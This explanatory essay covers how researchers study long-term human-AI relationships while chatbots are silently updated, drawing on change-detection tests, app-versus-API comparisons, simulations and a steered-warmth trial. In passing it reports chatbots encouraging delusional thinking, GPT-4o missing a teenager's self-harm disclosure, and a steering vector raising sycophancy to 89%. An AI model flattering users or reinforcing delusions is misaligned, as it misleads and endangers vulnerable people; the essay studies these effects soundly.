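# How to study human-AI relationships when the AI keeps changing

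## Why a changing chatbot is hard to study

In a human-AI relationship, a person repeatedly interacts with a chatbot as a social partner, a confidant or a source of support. Some people form one with a companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, whose makers offer it mainly for company. Others form one with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, often without seeking it. None of the 13 people whom Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had meant to start a romance with a chatbot, and several had begun by using one for job applications or role-play. At the time of the interviews, the relationships had lasted about ten months on average and 28 months at most.

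Much of what researchers want to know about human-AI relationships takes months to appear. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper mostly by Google researchers. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may only be curious, but ten mentions spread over ten weeks may point to something more serious. A safety test that looks at single sessions will miss this pattern. They therefore want researchers to treat the chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people over long periods, using psychologists' existing questionnaires.

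In a drug trial, the pill given on day 300 is the same as the one given on day 1. A chatbot has usually changed by then, and the longer a study runs, the more versions it spans. When comparing study designs, Mitchell and colleagues list drop-out, the effect of being watched and short duration as weaknesses of controlled trials, but not model updates, which would be a bigger problem in longer trials.

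### One user, one year

Nora is an invented user, an American who pays for ChatGPT Plus and talks to it most evenings from November 2025 to the end of October 2026. The changes she experiences are real and come from two public logs, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

On 22 January OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant, the model that answers most of Nora's messages, to make it more conversational. Nineteen days later it made the same model's tone more measured. On 5 May GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model. It asked fewer follow-up questions, used fewer emojis and drew more on her past chats. In June OpenAI rebuilt the memory feature, so that the software now chooses and updates the details it remembers about her. In August she got an updated GPT-5.6, and in October GPT-6.

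OpenAI's safety measures changed too. Since 2025 OpenAI has sent conversations that show signs of acute distress to models it considers better at handling them, so a different model may answer Nora halfway through a chat. From May she could also name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and reviewers see a serious risk of suicide. Days before she started, OpenAI added a section to its public document on intended behaviour. The section, aimed at relationships like hers, discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance.

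Nora sees the same product name and chat window throughout. If she tells a researcher in October that she feels closer to ChatGPT than she did the previous November, it is unclear what she has grown closer to.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes by layer. Together, the layers make up the deployed system, which is everything that shapes what the user sees.

| Layer | What it contains | A change in Nora's year |
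|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, the numbers that training produces | GPT-5.5 Instant replaces GPT-5.3 Instant |
| System | Standing instructions (the system prompt), safety filters, retrieval and memory, tools, routing between models, computing time per answer | New personality instructions in January, new memory in June |
| Surface | Differences between the chatbot app and the programming interface (API) that developers use, and a switch of model in mid-conversation | Another model answers when she seems distressed |

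A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a lasting name that can point to different snapshots over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, used the alias "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. A researcher who writes only "deepseek-chat" in a methods section could be referring to any of them.

A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall include undisclosed changes to a safety filter, even if the model's weights stay the same.

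OpenAI published and dated most of the changes in Nora's year, but the dates are less useful to a researcher than they look. The changes of January and February did not change the model's name, so a record that reads "GPT-5.2 Instant" covers at least three different behaviours. OpenAI also releases features in stages. The June memory upgrade went first to paying users in the United States and to others over the following weeks, so the announcement date does not show when a given person's chatbot changed. Some changes are accidental, so the company cannot announce them when they happen. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the time that one of its reasoning models spends on an answer, and by accident also shortened it for users who had chosen the longer setting. It restored that setting on 4 February.

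### Four difficulties

Silent updates change the treatment at times the researcher does not know. This makes a study hard to repeat, which is why *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) describes the systems as a moving target. It also limits the conclusions a finished study can support. Results with GPT-4 may not hold for its successors, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the step from one model version to the next among the threats to a trial's validity. Users make changes too. After updates and new safety rules, the people in Lee and colleagues' study rewrote their companions' instructions, kept documents of shared memories to feed back in, or moved the companion to another company's model. A chatbot with memory also changes without any update from its maker. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), its behaviour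 depends on its accumulated history with the user, so two people using the same snapshot can receive rather different treatment.

People choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot or join a study, and this self-selection means that those who take part differ from other people from the start. People who confide in a chatbot may already have been lonelier than non-users, in which case comparing the two groups can't separate the loneliness that led people to the chatbot from any that it caused. People also drop out of long studies, which is called attrition. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and went back to them about a year later. Only 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers applied a statistical correction for who came back, but such a correction depends on correctly modelling why people leave. If the people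 the chatbot hurt most were also the least willing to answer again, and nothing in the first survey predicted this, the analysis will largely miss the harm.

Companies control the data that would help with both problems. OpenAI can record which model and settings produced each of Nora's answers, but neither Nora nor an outside researcher can. No provider that Abraham and Bucknall could check disclosed which snapshot runs its consumer chatbot. Most long-running conversation records are also privately held, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so outsiders work from transcripts that users have published or donated. Those transcripts reintroduce self-selection, and they do not by themselves show which filters or standing instructions were in force.

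The last difficulty is the shifting baseline, a change over time in the users, norms or available alternatives against which a study measures an effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults now report using AI every day. When a technology spreads that far, later users are unlikely to resemble the first ones, so the average user can change even if no individual does. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of conversations over time, addresses this by splitting users into cohorts by start date, so that the arrival of new users is not mistaken for a change in existing ones. The comparison group also changes. Giving up ChatGPT once meant roughly giving up chatbots, but a participant who does so today can switch to Claude or Grok.

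### What a study of "chatbot use" estimates

Suppose a researcher wants a single number for the effect of chatbot use on loneliness. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study tries to measure its estimand. To define it, the researcher has to specify which effect, of what, on whom, and over what period, but "chatbot use" doesn't specify exactly what is having the effect.

Medicine had this problem long before chatbots. The usual mathematics of cause and effect assumes that each person has one potential outcome under each treatment, meaning one result that would follow if they received it. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) works out what happens when this assumption fails. In its running example, any of three surgeons of unequal skill might operate on a patient. Each surgeon is a version of the treatment "surgery", so the patient has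 three potential outcomes under it. Similarly, ChatGPT before and after an update is two versions of a treatment under one label.

Write $Y(1,k)$ for a person's loneliness if they use version $k$ of the chatbot, $Y(0)$ for their loneliness without it, and $p_k$ for the share of use that falls on version $k$. $E$ stands for the mean over people. A study that ignores versions then estimates

$$\sum_k p_k\,E[Y(1,k)] \;-\; E[Y(0)]$$

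It is the average of the mean outcomes under each version, weighted by each version's share of use, minus the mean outcome without the chatbot.

In a hypothetical example, version A of a chatbot lowers loneliness by 2 points, version B raises it by 6, and A accounts for three quarters of use. The average effect is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0, so researchers would conclude that chatbots make no difference. If the company moves traffic until B has three quarters, researchers who repeated the study would find an average effect of 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 6 = +4, even though neither the versions nor the people have changed. If the company then retires A, the effect becomes +6, which neither study would have reported.

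The formula also simplifies by assuming that which version people get is unrelated to how they would respond. Since October, paying ChatGPT users have had one GPT-6 model, Sol, and free users another, Luna. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a similar case, in which a patient's health plan affects both whether they have surgery and which surgeon operates. They prove that a researcher can estimate the overall effect without knowing who got which version, provided the analysis adjusts for such common causes of treatment and version as well as for the usual confounders. If treatment is randomly assigned, this adjustment is unnecessary. Adjusting is harder with chatbots than in the surgery example, since people may pay for a subscription because they are already attached. The order of versions probably matters too, because a warm version followed by a cool one is a different experience from the reverse.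 Over a year, $k$ should therefore stand for a whole sequence of versions.

The average can still be useful. VanderWeele and Hernan defend it for a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but cannot choose the surgeon, and a parent or regulator is in much the same position with ChatGPT. But they warn that "better on average" always refers to the current way of assigning versions. A hospital's surgeons will mostly still be there next year, while chatbot versions are replaced much faster. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and GPT-5.2 in June, and GPT-5.3 Instant was due to follow about three months after its successor arrived in May. A study of Nora's first six months would average over models she could no longer choose by the autumn, quite possibly before the paper came out.

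The alternative is to study each version as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan show that this works if researchers know which version each person received and can rule out confounding, though with many versions, each one has few people. Chatbot researchers would need a version log, a dated record of the version and settings each participant used, which only the companies can currently keep.

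### Four points in four weeks

In a hypothetical study, researchers measure how attached people feel to a chatbot, let them use it for four weeks, and measure again. The company updates the model at the end of week two, and by the end of week four attachment has risen by 4 points. At least three explanations fit this result.

| Account | Effect of four weeks' exposure | Effect of the update | Rise the study sees | Rise in a group kept on the old version |
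|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exposure | +4 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| All update | 0 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Opposite effects | +7 | −3 | +4 | +7 |

Any two numbers that add up to 4 would fit the result equally well. The study has one equation and two unknowns, so recruiting more participants would only make the estimate of 4 more precise. Which account is right matters in practice, because under the third, the chatbot builds attachment much faster than the study suggests and the update was slowing it. An effect of exposure is plausible, since participants in every condition of *Tailored to you* reported growing closeness to the chatbot over successive sessions.

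A measurement at week two is not enough to tell the accounts apart. If exposure adds attachment steadily, then under the third account, attachment should rise 3.5 points in the first half and 0.5 in the second. But the readings would be identical if attachment grew fast and then leveled off, and the update did nothing. Adding a group without a chatbot does not settle the question either, because exposure and the update both happen only in the group that has one. The accounts can be separated by adding a comparable group that keeps the old version for all four weeks, as in the last column of the table.

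Few studies have a comparison group of similar users whose chatbot did not change. Mitchell and colleagues divide the field into controlled trials, field studies of people's ordinary use, and simulations in which a language model plays the user. Trials can show cause and effect but typically last only weeks. Field studies are closer to life but cannot easily establish causes. Simulations expose nobody to harm but tend to become unrealistic over long periods. Some finer distinctions matter more when the chatbot changes. A trial can hold the model fixed or use the commercial product as it is offered to the public. Field studies include surveys and interviews that follow the same people over time, as well as analyses of conversation records. Repeating the same prompts every month can show that the chatbot changed, but not how the change affected users. Natural experiments use an outside event,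 such as OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, and come closest to providing the missing comparison group when the event affects some users but not others who are otherwise alike.

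## Measuring how the chatbot itself changes

Keeping a version log requires knowing when the chatbot changed. Researchers outside the companies can rely on what the companies publish or test the chatbot directly.

### What companies disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) grades companies on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models after release. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that run other companies' models. One rater answered 29 questions about each developer using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree.

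The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. That average includes points for things like a policy on retiring old models. By far the most important question for research on relationships is whether the company discloses which dated snapshot is answering in its consumer chatbot. The question applied to the consumer chatbots of seven of the nine developers, and none of the seven disclosed the snapshot. A label such as "GPT-5" did not count, because it names a family of models. Only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.

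The API is better documented. All nine developers offer dated or numbered model names there, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through its ten releases so that existing software would keep working. Anyone who wrote down the date can use DeepSeek's release notes to work out the version afterwards.

Even with a dated model name, researchers have to trust the company about which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders check that the model behind a name is the one described in its safety report. Replicate, which hosts models, offers something close to this by labeling each deployed version with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content, so a researcher can confirm later that nothing in it has changed.

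The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may have changed its chatbot very little. To find out whether a chatbot changed, someone has to test it.

### How outsiders detect an undisclosed change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-cited test, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same questions. When the model was asked whether a number was prime and told to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June snapshot labeled nearly all 1,000 numbers composite, and half were prime, so its accuracy was close to chance. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Much of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to an instruction, not from a loss of arithmetic ability. GPT-3.5 improved on the same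 task over the same months.

OpenAI had publicly dated both snapshots, so Chen and colleagues were comparing two known versions. Someone looking for a silent update doesn't know whether anything has changed, and a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same reply twice. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, and 2.8% of its answers changed in one case and 7.0% in the other. A tester has to show that the difference between two dates is larger than this noise.

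Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a general procedure:

1. The tester fixes a set of 20 to 25 prompts and keeps all settings the same throughout.
2. The tester sends each prompt about ten times and stores the replies as the old batch.
3. Some weeks later, the tester does the same again to get a new batch.
4. A formula turns the two batches into one number for how different they are.
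5. The tester works out how often chance alone would produce a number that large.

For step 4, take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). Let $a$ be the average count for pairs within the old batch, $b$ the average within the new batch, and $c$ the average for pairs with one reply from each. The difference is then

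$$D = a + b - 2c$$

If the chatbot has not changed, replies from different batches resemble each other as much as replies from the same batch, and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose replies match at 12 positions on average within the old batch, 14 within the new one, and 9 across the two. Then $D$ = 12 + 14 − 18 = 8.

To judge whether 8 is large, the tester can pool all the replies, deal them at random into two batches and recompute $D$, repeating this, say, a thousand times. If only 20 of the thousand shuffles give 8 or more, chance alone would produce a $D$ that large about 2% of the time. Gao and colleagues report a change when this figure is below 5%. That threshold is also the false-alarm rate, so the test will report a change one time in twenty even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

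The test also misses some changes. Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had deliberately altered, for example by compressing the weights, and in the median case it caught the alteration 77.4% of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. This comparison was possible because Llama's weights are public. With ChatGPT, researchers can only compare new replies with earlier ones, which they have to collect when their study begins because they can't collect them later.

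False alarms add up when the test is repeated. A weekly test at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 93%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes, unless the tester collects more replies, which costs money.

Cheaper methods have made frequent testing practical. To choose each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each an address at which one company serves one model. They compared each day's average log probabilities with those of the day before. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference was large in itself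 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is reassuring for researchers who use a dated snapshot through OpenAI's own API. But a copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service appeared to change once. When the team asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

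In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, they developed a test that needs only the text of the reply. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model usually begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. The tester finds these prompts by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. Even a tiny change in the model's weights tends to break the tie, so the model stops alternating.

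One such prompt is not enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, three fresh samples will all show the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½) even when nothing has changed. The team therefore combined up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found 8 changes across 53 endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which the host Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

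At GPT-4.1's prices, testing one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $146 with Gao and colleagues' method, $2.20 with tied prompts and $0.14 with log probabilities. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for a study that runs for months, at least where the API allows these requests.

Such tests have three limitations. The model may change while the tester is still collecting a batch, which blurs the comparison, as *You've Changed* (2025) points out. A company could also recognise odd prompts and treat them differently, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which a lone "x" does not. Finally, a pass covers only the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that a pass does not prove the service is running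 the right one. A test built on Wikipedia passages might well miss a change that affected only how a chatbot responds to a declaration of love, so researchers who study relationships should include prompts like those their participants send.

The cheap tests can also be too sensitive. The log-probability method responds to changes in hardware or serving software as well as changes in the model, and it does not show which changed. An alarm is best treated as a reason to look more closely at what the chatbot now says to people.

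### Why the app can change when the API does not

These methods all work through an API, but people like Nora use an app. The company can change the app's system prompt, memory, safety filters or routing without changing the model that developers use through the API. Developers write their own instructions, so a test through the API would probably have missed the new personality instructions that Nora's chatbot received in January.

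In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues measured how much a chatbot's behaviour can differ between the chat app and the API. They ran 14 scripted scenarios, each 20 turns long, to see whether the chatbot encouraged or resisted delusional and conspiratorial thinking, and two people graded the replies. For GPT-4o, harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the app showed more harmful and less helpful behaviour than the API. Researchers therefore cannot estimate how the app behaves by adjusting API results by a standard amount.

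*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies do not reveal exactly which model answers in the app, so the researchers had to match each app to the API model that seemed closest. Outsiders cannot fix this weakness. The gap between app and API scores may come partly from filters and instructions and partly from a different model snapshot.

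Researchers can instead test the app itself, using new accounts with memory switched off. This is slower, testers can't control randomness or see log probabilities, and several companies' terms restrict benchmarking. It also shows only how the chatbot responds to a new user, whereas Nora's can draw on a year of her conversations.

### Whether the changes are social ones

None of the statistical tests can show whether a chatbot has become warmer or more possessive. To measure that, researchers have to define the behaviour and grade replies for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues did this twice for GPT-5, two months apart and through the same API alias, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Participants who joined a study two months apart could therefore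 have talked to quite different chatbots under the same name.

The broadest evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 alongside a trial with human participants. Each model answered 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The paper uses this term to mean humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release date (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), or nearly two points over two years, which is a substantial shift on this scale.

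The result supports the idea that surveys of chatbot users in 2023 and 2025 studied different treatments. It is less informative about any single product because the trend covers many developers' models and counts each equally, however many people use it. Language models wrote the pool of test cases that the prompts came from, and some of those cases asked a model to describe its response instead of giving one. The interval covers statistical uncertainty in the slope but not possible errors in GPT-4.1's judgments of warmth. The data stop in 2025, around the time OpenAI began to discourage language that fosters emotional reliance, so extending the line through 2026 would be unwise.

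When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, many users protested that the newer models lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns each, including grief, panic attacks and a romantic approach to the chatbot. They ran each conversation five times on each model with identical user messages, which gave 2,100 replies. An automated grader scored the replies from 1 to 10.

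| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115), but the changes in the other two rows would rarely occur by chance (p of about 0.001 or less). The most serious gap, which is not visible in the averages, appears in a conversation with a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis at the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. This difference is large, although it is based on five runs per model.

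Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had misdiagnosed the change, and that the newer models were no less empathetic but were more alert to danger and less careful with advice. The claim that users were wrong about empathy seems too strong. Median empathy was 9 out of 10 for all three models, so the scale had little room to show a difference. The main test treated the conversations as unrelated even though every model faced the same 14 scripts, which probably made small differences harder to find. The grader is a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against clinicians' scores. The study also ran the models through the API with a short system prompt, and it tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The users who protested may have been wrong about empathy, or they may have noticed something in the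 app that this test wasn't designed to measure.

Scripted messages also limit the study because the invented user says the same next line whether the chatbot's last reply was warm or cold, while a real person might open up or leave.

### Simulated relationships

A simulated user, played by a language model, can react to what the chatbot says. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this to relationships that last 30 simulated days. They tested six models against 24 risks, such as encouraging dependence or discouraging offline friendships, with simulated users aged 3 to 29. For each risk, they created three versions of the user with different levels of psychological vulnerability, which gave 432 relationships (6 × 24 × 3) and 12,960 simulated person-days.

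Each day, the software writes three possible scenes and selects one. The simulated user then talks with the chatbot for up to seven turns. Afterwards, another program stores a summary as memory and adjusts numbers between 0 and 1 that represent the user's state, such as separation anxiety or craving for attachment. No number can move by more than 0.2 in a day. The simulated user acts on the new numbers the next day. At the end, GPT-4.1 grades each day's conversation from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

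Shen and colleagues report that short tests overestimate safety. They measured the share of relationships whose running average score stayed at or above the first day's score. That share fell to between 37.5% and 55.6% by day 30, depending on the model. Because it had almost levelled off by day 20, they infer that a test should last about 20 simulated days.

This measure would fall even if the chatbot's behaviour never got worse. Every relationship starts at 100%, because on day one the running average is the first day's score. If daily scores only fluctuated around a constant level, very roughly half of the relationships would start on a better day than average, and their running averages would then fall below that first score. The share would end up somewhere near the reported range and flatten as the averages settled. The chatbot's behaviour may still have deteriorated, but the average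 score for each day would show this more clearly than the curve. The overall scores avoid this problem. The lowest of them, about 1.9 out of 4, was for promoting the independence of users aged 19 to 29.

The test's main advantage for studying a changing chatbot is that researchers can rerun it. When a company releases a new snapshot, they can test it with the same simulated users within days, without exposing any child to a possibly harmful version. They can attribute a difference in scores to the update only if they run each combination several times and keep the simulated users and the grader fixed. Repeated runs are necessary because the scenes branch at random, and Shen and colleagues ran each combination only once. GPT-4o played the youngest and oldest users and GPT-4.1 did the grading, so once OpenAI withdraws either model, the test will change as well as the chatbot. Open-weight models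 would suit both roles better because researchers can keep the files.

Shen and colleagues tested the grader reasonably well. Three experts scored 100 conversations without seeing its scores, and their consensus agreed with it at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The usual objection to simulated users is that they may not behave like people, and the check on them was weaker. Experts screened candidate models for how convincingly they played each age group. A simulated teenager also talks to the chatbot every day for a month and never gets bored or makes a new friend. More fundamentally, the rules that make the user more anxious or attached after a conversation are the designers' assumptions about how chatbots affect people. A finding that the simulated user became dependent partly restates those assumptions.

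That objection rules out simulations as evidence of harm to users, but it is a weaker objection to comparisons between versions. If the simulated teenager is unrealistic in the same way with the old and new snapshots, much of the error cancels out. It will not cancel if real people respond to the change in ways the simulated ones do not, for instance by confiding much more in a warmer chatbot. Researchers can check for this only by studying real people who are using a known version.

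## Trials with a model held fixed

Some researchers run their trials on a frozen model, whose weights and settings they keep unchanged for the whole study. If attachment to the model rises by 4 points in four weeks, an update cannot be the reason.

### Three ways to freeze a model

The most secure way to hold a model fixed is to download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run it on machines the researchers control. No company can then alter it or take it away. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call such a version fixed by definition, but they warn that hardware, software versions and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) can all change what the same model writes. They advise researchers to report these details, note where and when they downloaded the files, and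 keep a copy in case the publisher removes them. Researchers must pay for the computers, and they cannot study ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way.

Researchers can also use a dated snapshot through a company's API. This is easier, and the model is closer to the ones people use. The researchers still write their own system prompt and decide what the chatbot remembers, but they have to rely on the company's assurance that the snapshot stays the same. The software around it may also change. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects temperature and two related settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is. To repeat an older Claude experiment that set the temperature, a team would need an earlier version of the API as well as the same snapshot. A snapshot can also behave differently depending on the host. Abraham and Bucknall point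 out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

An alias such as OpenAI's "chat-latest" does not hold the model fixed, because it points to the newest model that paying ChatGPT users get. OpenAI changed the alias on 24 November 2026 and promised regular updates, according to its *Changelog*.

The third option is a host that identifies each version by a content hash, as Replicate does. Older versions remain available, so a second team can request the exact version used in a published trial. This suits researchers who cannot run a large model themselves. However, Replicate does not disclose the numerical precision at which it runs a model, and a matching hash does not identify the hardware. Researchers without the files also rely on the host to report the hash honestly and to stay in business.

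### When the company retires the model

A trial on a rented model snapshot can be repeated only while somebody still offers that snapshot. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of these mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Where a model had a retirement date, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. The problem is probably larger than this, because the count leaves out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and readers can't tell which version those papers used.

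Retirement can also interrupt a trial that is still running. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, and it switched the model off on 30 November. A three-week trial fits easily into that notice period. A study that followed each person for a year would have had to enrol its last participant within about two months of the snapshot's date.

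Companies have begun to respond, though so far mostly by storing old models rather than offering them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It lists lost research among the downsides of retiring models, but says Anthropic retires them anyway because the cost of serving them grows with their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to researchers and developers who apply for API access. The update does not promise the same for other models. Stored weights make a later replication possible in principle, but an outside team would need Anthropic's permission and could not check that the restored model was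 the original.

### Warmth as a dose

The most detailed results from a frozen model come from Kirk and colleagues, who varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with the user. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction.

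To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If $h$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the vector, the steered model works with

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

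The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At 0, Llama behaves as Meta released it. At +1 it is warmest, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

An instruction in the system prompt would have been simpler, but users can get a chatbot to abandon its instructions. Kirk and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked mid-conversation for a different manner, such as that of a close friend. Models given a personality by prompt shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered Llama (dose 0) changed about as easily as the prompted models. Freezing the weights is therefore not enough to hold the treatment fixed, because participants can change the chatbot's manner by asking. For this reason, the main analysis compares the warm versions (doses above 0) with the cold ones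 (doses below 0) and relies less on the unsteered model.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. In separate tests, the rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a few per cent over the range used in the trial. Participants therefore received a mixture of friendliness and flattery, and the trial cannot show which of them produced an effect.

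In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race, signed up to talk to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the trial, and drop-out rates did not differ between conditions. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

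The table shows the main differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
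| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", as seen in addiction, because the chatbot's appeal faded while attachment grew. The fading appeal is well supported by about 37,000 ratings of a model that stayed the same throughout. But about half of the narrowing came from people coming to like the cold versions more. Each participant used only one version, so some may have compared it with ChatGPT at first and with itself by the end.

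The growth in attachment is less certain. The study measured separation distress with one question, about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. The rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily deepening bond. The extra rise with warm versions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The evidence for an overall difference between warm and cold versions is much stronger.

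Participants' behaviour was consistent with this. At the end, they could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session, although people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Kirk and colleagues also classified people by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That share may be inflated, because sadness in the last week pushed many people's trends upward. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more reliable because everyone faced the same ending. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

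Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Participants seem to have found the warmest version excessive.

Warmth did not measurably improve people's psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and wellbeing into two scores. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small benefit of warmth over four weeks.

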